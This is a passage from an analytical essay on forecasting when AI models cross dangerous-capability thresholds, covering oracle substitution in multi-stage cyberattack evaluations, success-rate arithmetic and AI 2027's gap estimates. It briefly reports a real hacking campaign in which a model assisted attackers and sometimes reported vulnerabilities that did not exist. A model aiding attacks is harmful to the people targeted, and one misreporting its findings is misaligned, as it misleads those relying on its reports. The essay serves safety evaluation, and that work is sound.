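If everything else stays the same, the agent's score with perfect search is a ceiling, as in Ng's analysis, so the museum agent can't get beyond 75% by searching better. It can reach 60% without perfect search, though. If the score rises in proportion to search quality, closing two thirds of the gap between its current search and a perfect one would be enough.

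A small gain is therefore more useful to a forecaster than a large one. If the right documents had raised the score only to 50%, the museum would know that better searching alone could not reach 60%. The rise to 75% shows only that some improvement in searching would be enough, and that improvement could come with the next update to the scaffold or take years. Oracle substitution doesn't measure how fast models are getting better at finding documents. To forecast a date, evaluators would also need a trend for that stage, like the one Jaffe and Sherburn found for experiment design, and would have to work out which point on it is good enough for the whole task.

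The accuracy of the upper bound also depends on the supplied answer. The bound will be too high if the answer leaks extra information, or too low if the agent overlooks the answer.

Partly improving a subskill often seems to bring part of the gain. In *ORACLE-SWE*, the weaker model still gained 19 to 28 points when it received a stronger model's tests instead of the real ones. But Wu and colleagues' more accurate distance model made one detector worse, so a gain isn't guaranteed.

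### Why several stages improve at once

A new model normally replaces the old one at every stage. Better reading helps the museum agent at two stages, and a model that keeps track of a long record will do better at almost every stage. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI regards the hacking ability of recent models as a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and programming. If so, a developer that trains a model to program better may unintentionally improve its performance at several stages of an attack.

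Engineers sometimes improve one stage by itself, usually by changing the scaffold. For example, adding a calculator to the museum agent affects little besides its arithmetic. The forecasting argument therefore works better for a new tool than for a new model, though an addition can still help at several stages, as the knowledge base did in Yu and colleagues' study.

In a long chain, as in the earlier example with ten stages, steady gains at every stage produce a late, rapid rise in the final score. If the stages are independent and each has success rate p, the end-to-end rate is p^10, and perfecting any one stage adds p^9 − p^10:

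| Success rate of every stage | End-to-end rate | Gain from perfecting one stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.6% | 0.4 points |
| 70% | 2.8% | 1.2 points |
| 80% | 10.7% | 2.7 points |
| 90% | 34.9% | 3.9 points |
| 95% | 59.9% | 3.2 points |

Raising every stage from 60% to 70% adds about two points, while raising every stage from 80% to 90% adds 24. Perfecting a single stage always adds less than four points. Suppose a developer sets a threshold at an end-to-end rate of 50%, and every stage is at 80%. Evaluators who replaced one stage at a time would correctly find that no single subskill could take the agent to the threshold, but the agent would still cross it once every stage reached about 93%.

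Test scores can stay near zero and then rise sharply. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, from the security-testing company Irregular, reports that models scored close to zero on the company's hardest private challenges until mid-2025, then reached roughly 60% by late autumn. Scores on the easy and medium challenges had risen steadily for 18 months. The hard challenges require the solver to combine several weaknesses and figure out undocumented software, so there are more points at which an attempt can fail.

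The pattern is consistent with a chain of gradually improving stages, but it doesn't rule out a sudden gain in one subskill that only the hard challenges need. Irregular attributes the improvement to a combination of better reasoning, training data and scaffolds. Each point on its curves averages the best models of the time, and the scaffolds differed between dates, so the results can't separate these causes.

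Improvement at one stage may also make the other stages harder. Yu and colleagues' agents did worse at exploiting the systems they had needed help to diagnose, and an agent that was better at diagnosis would reach the exploitation stage with more of those systems. Rodriguez and colleagues also expect attackers to adapt as AI changes the resources each stage requires, so they plan to keep updating their set of typical attacks. A current bottleneck may therefore matter less in future attacks.

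### Routes that evaluators did not plan

Testers who supply the correct answer for a stage have to decide first which route the agent should take. AISI planted no route in Zero Energy, so a substitution experiment along a path the testers chose could have revealed a large obstacle that neither successful model needed to pass.

If an agent stays below a threshold even with perfect answers at one stage, evaluators have shown only that improving that stage alone would not be enough on the route they tested. The agent might still cross the threshold by another route, which makes the upper bound less reassuring. This matters less in tests with a narrow path, such as ExploitBench, where the agent must use a particular flaw in a particular program.

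A person can also do the stage the model is bad at. Irregular describes a real hacking campaign, known as GTG-1002, in which people chose the targets, checked the model's output and made the key decisions. These people were imperfect oracles, but they were available immediately. The model helped with much of the rest of the campaign, and sometimes reported weaknesses that didn't exist.

For a threshold that concerns help to human attackers, like Google's for cyber, a large substitution gain may therefore be better evidence of what a skilled person could do with today's model than of what future models could do. In that case, it would be a mistake to wait for a model that has the missing subskill. For a threshold that requires the model to act without human help, the same gain is at most an early warning.

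### From a score to the wording of a threshold

Forecasters can predict a score well and still misjudge when a developer will declare a threshold crossed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people, most of them early in their careers and expecting rapid progress. Their median forecast for the best score at the end of 2025 on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems, was 1.1, and the actual score was 1.13. They were also close on FrontierMath, forecasting 40% when the result was 40.7%. They underestimated progress on Cybench, forecasting 62% when the result was 82%.

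The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings, under the 2023 version of its framework:

| Change in OpenAI's rating | Median probability | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion, medium to high | 40% | No result, because OpenAI removed the category |

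Four questions are too few to judge anyone's calibration, but the mistakes are informative. Many forecasters reasoned that models would struggle to devise new biological threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right about that. But a model could also meet OpenAI's definition by giving enough help to people with basic training, and the forecasters underestimated progress there. A substitution experiment on devising new threats would have tested the wrong half of the definition. The persuasion question had a different problem. The developer deleted the threshold, so no experiment could have predicted when a model would cross it.

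Epoch AI also warns that a high score on RE-Bench doesn't imply that AI can automate research. The benchmark's tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves parallel projects and millions of lines of code.

The wording of a threshold affects how serious this problem is. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity describes what a model can do, which evaluators can at least approximate in a test. Google's level for cyber depends on expected harm, which a success rate alone can't measure because it also varies with how many attackers use the model and how well defenders respond.

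### Counting the help an agent needs

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a set of dangerous-capability evaluations that measured how much help an agent needed from a human expert to complete a task. With this method, evaluators can look for the least help that would have been enough, instead of supplying a complete answer. The researchers also asked forecasters to predict when models would reach certain capability levels.

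Counting the bits of help an agent needs is useful for forecasting, as a simple example shows. Suppose an agent proposes eight possible next steps whenever it gets stuck, only one of them is right, and an expert points to it. The expert gives the agent three bits of information each time, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. An agent that gets stuck five times needs 15 bits. If it had to choose at random, it would succeed on average once in 32,768 runs. A later model that gets stuck only twice needs 6 bits, and choosing at random it would succeed on average once in 64 runs.

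Both models would probably score zero in a test of twenty runs, but the newer one needs less than half as much help. Success rates multiply across the steps of a chain, while bits of help add up, so steady progress appears as a steady fall in the help needed long before the overall success rate visibly rises. This makes bits of help much better for fitting a trend than success rates that are all zero.

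Measuring the expert's help in bits has weaknesses too. A hint that contains an unpublished fact may count the same as a reminder to reread the instructions, although a model could learn to do without the reminder much sooner. The expert also steers the agent along a route the expert knows. If the help needed falls from 15 bits to 6, a forecaster still has to judge how soon the agent will no longer need the remaining 6.

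Rodriguez and colleagues later proposed tracking cost instead, by measuring how much AI lowers the cost of each stage in a "basket" of typical attacks, as economists measure inflation with a basket of goods. Costs add up across stages, as bits do, so making one stage free can cut the total by no more than that stage's share. By their experts' estimates, making weaponization free would save about 36% of the total on average. This limit is easy to calculate, but like the limit from a perfect answer, it can't be used to predict when AI will reach it.

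### Benchmarks and gaps

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to turn a list of missing subskills into dates. It is the forecast behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about rapid AI progress, and it estimates when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. The definition leaves out choosing research ideas, so it covers less than Anthropic's and Google's thresholds for automated research.

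Their "benchmarks and gaps" method has two steps. It starts with the date when AI will reach a score of 1.5 on RE-Bench, roughly what they expect from the best human experts with eight hours per task. The forecasters then list what such a system would still lack and estimate how long each gap would take to close. Two forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made their own estimates. The medians, in months of progress at the 2024 pace, were:

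| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handling month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Working in large, complex programs | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Handling several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialising in the company's own work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Becoming much cheaper and faster | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything not on the list | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

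Each milestone includes the ones before it, so a system crosses the gaps in order and the total time is the sum of the times for each gap. To allow for shared progress, each estimate covers only what remains after the earlier gaps, which is why connected projects take so little extra time, and the simulation assumes that if one gap is long, the others probably will be too. The simulation also speeds up progress along the way because better AI helps build better AI.

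Nobody measured these gaps by giving an agent correct answers. The estimate for working without feedback comes closest to an experiment. RE-Bench agents can check their scores at any time, so the forecasters considered how much worse agents do when they can't. Jurkovic estimated that trying many solutions and keeping the best is equivalent to four to eight months of progress, and that this is about a third of the whole gap. That gives 12 to 24 months, or 6 to 12 if earlier progress has already closed half the gap. Jurkovic's median was nevertheless 3 months, partly because training on easily checked tasks might carry over to other tasks. The number is mostly judgement, and Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledge that this is true of the forecast as a whole.

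The table also shows that the forecasters disagreed about what would hold AI back longest. Lifland and Jurkovic both chose long tasks. FutureSearch chose the lack of feedback and gave it six times as many months as Jurkovic did. FutureSearch praised the method in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, but from the same list of missing subskills it got a median of 2032, compared with 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic.

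*Comments on AI 2027* raises the more basic objection that people have poor intuitions about which capabilities a job requires, so they keep discovering new gaps after AI has closed the old ones. One reply was that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from real work, although people had once made the same mistake about chess. The row for anything not on the list partly answers the objection, but the estimate in that row is a guess about things nobody has thought of. Other critics complained that most of the gap estimates weren't based on data. The forecasters agreed that more data would be better but said it wasn't yet feasible to get it for everything that mattered.

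A mistake in the model's code also moved Lifland's median by about nine months, because it exaggerated how much AI would speed up its own development. In May 2025, changes to other assumptions moved the median from December 2028 to March 2030.

All of these medians are still in the future, so the method has no final result. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. The length of coding tasks that AI could handle was on schedule, growing at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the forecasting model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. It was well behind a graph the group had originally shared, but that graph contained an error.

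By August 2026 the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Some of that rise may come from the group dropping the old predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks. One of these was a clear miss, a forecast of 85% on SWE-bench Verified when the best result was 74.5%. Neither grading tests the sizes of the individual gaps, so progress could be on schedule overall even if every row of the table were wrong.

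### Extrapolating from whole tasks

Forecasters can extrapolate the trend in whole-task scores instead of dividing the work into stages. The usual measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Whole-task scores include gains from any stage and by any route the model takes, so forecasters don't have to assume that subskills improve one at a time.

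The trends have been strong but unstable. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. The estimated time for a sixteenfold increase, which takes four doublings, therefore fell from 32 months to about 19. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a new trend. It also states that the evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold.

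Some of the uncertainty comes from the tests. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest took 12. The newest models completed almost all of them even with a tight limit on how much text they could process, so the tests could hardly measure the models' ability. Without the limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

Other groups found broadly similar rates. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks using data from METR, which evaluates AI models. The Decoder reported that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found a doubling time of 5.7 months for hacking tasks since 2024, compared with 9.8 months since 2019. The similar pace in hacking and ordinary software is consistent with general improvements driving both, but doesn't prove it.

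*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extrapolates such trends more cautiously than most papers. It extends METR's data to tasks that take a working day, week, month and year, leaving out models with a horizon above 16 hours at 50% reliability. It then repeats the calculation 10,000 times with different samples of models. The resulting ranges reflect uncertainty from the choice of models but not from the choice of tasks, and the paper describes its dates as an extrapolation, not a forecast of when AI will replace software products. It also fits the trend to older models alone and compares the result with later ones, but notes that a good match in the past can't validate predictions about the future.

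Forecasting from a trend still requires choosing an end point, which is as hard here as it is with substitution results. Lifland and Jurkovic also made a simpler forecast from time horizons. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten working years on METR's scale, and Jurkovic thought six weeks. That 80-fold difference is more than six doublings, which would take more than two years at the 4.5-month doubling time both used.

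The AI Futures Project now considers this a serious weakness. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* adds forecasts based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue. The project prefers the speed-up forecast because its forecasters find it easier to say how large a speed-up would amount to full automation of coding. The current speed-up is harder to measure, and they rely partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, took some confidence from getting similar dates with all three methods. But he chose the inputs for all three himself, and the forecasters acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

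Bottlenecks can also change trends. Another author suggests that poor judgement and unreliable conduct, rather than technical skill, may come to limit how much AI speeds up programming. If judgement and reliability improve more slowly than technical skill, the trend would slow, and extrapolating from past scores would not predict this. Substitution experiments could, because they can show that another stage will limit the agent once the current bottleneck is gone.

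### Forecasts that someone has checked

No published study appears to have used substitution results to predict that a model would cross a capability threshold and then checked whether it did. CapaBench tested predictions about combinations of modules, but it did not substitute correct answers or use a threshold.

The closest thing to a properly checked forecast concerns a much simpler ability. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) predicts when a language model in training will develop induction heads, components that help it continue a pattern from earlier in a text. The forecast uses an earlier sign inside the model and gives a range of times for each training run. The researchers fixed their method in advance, and it passed a blind test. It also gave no false alarms in 18 training runs where they had deliberately prevented the ability from developing, though with so few runs the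 true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 15%. A frontier model crosses a given threshold only once, so researchers can't repeat the test as they can with small training runs like these.

A method from 2024 accounts more directly for the fact that real progress is general. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task, which brought out the ability earlier than usual. From the results, they could predict whether the ability would have emerged in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. Extra training can improve every stage a little, which is probably closer to the effect of a new model than making one stage perfect.

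*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes to predict how much a new model would help people cause harm from its scores on several benchmarks. The prediction is a weighted sum,

U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ,

where U is the harmful help, each B is a benchmark score, and each β is a weight that researchers estimate from trials with older models. Slow and expensive trials with people would then be necessary only as spot checks, or when the predicted harm passed a set limit. The benchmarks could measure separate subskills, in which case the weights would show which ones matter most. But if each new model is better at nearly everything, past data can't reveal which improvement caused the extra harm, and the weights will be unreliable. Oracle substitution changes one stage while the model stays the same, which is exactly the kind of variation those data lack.
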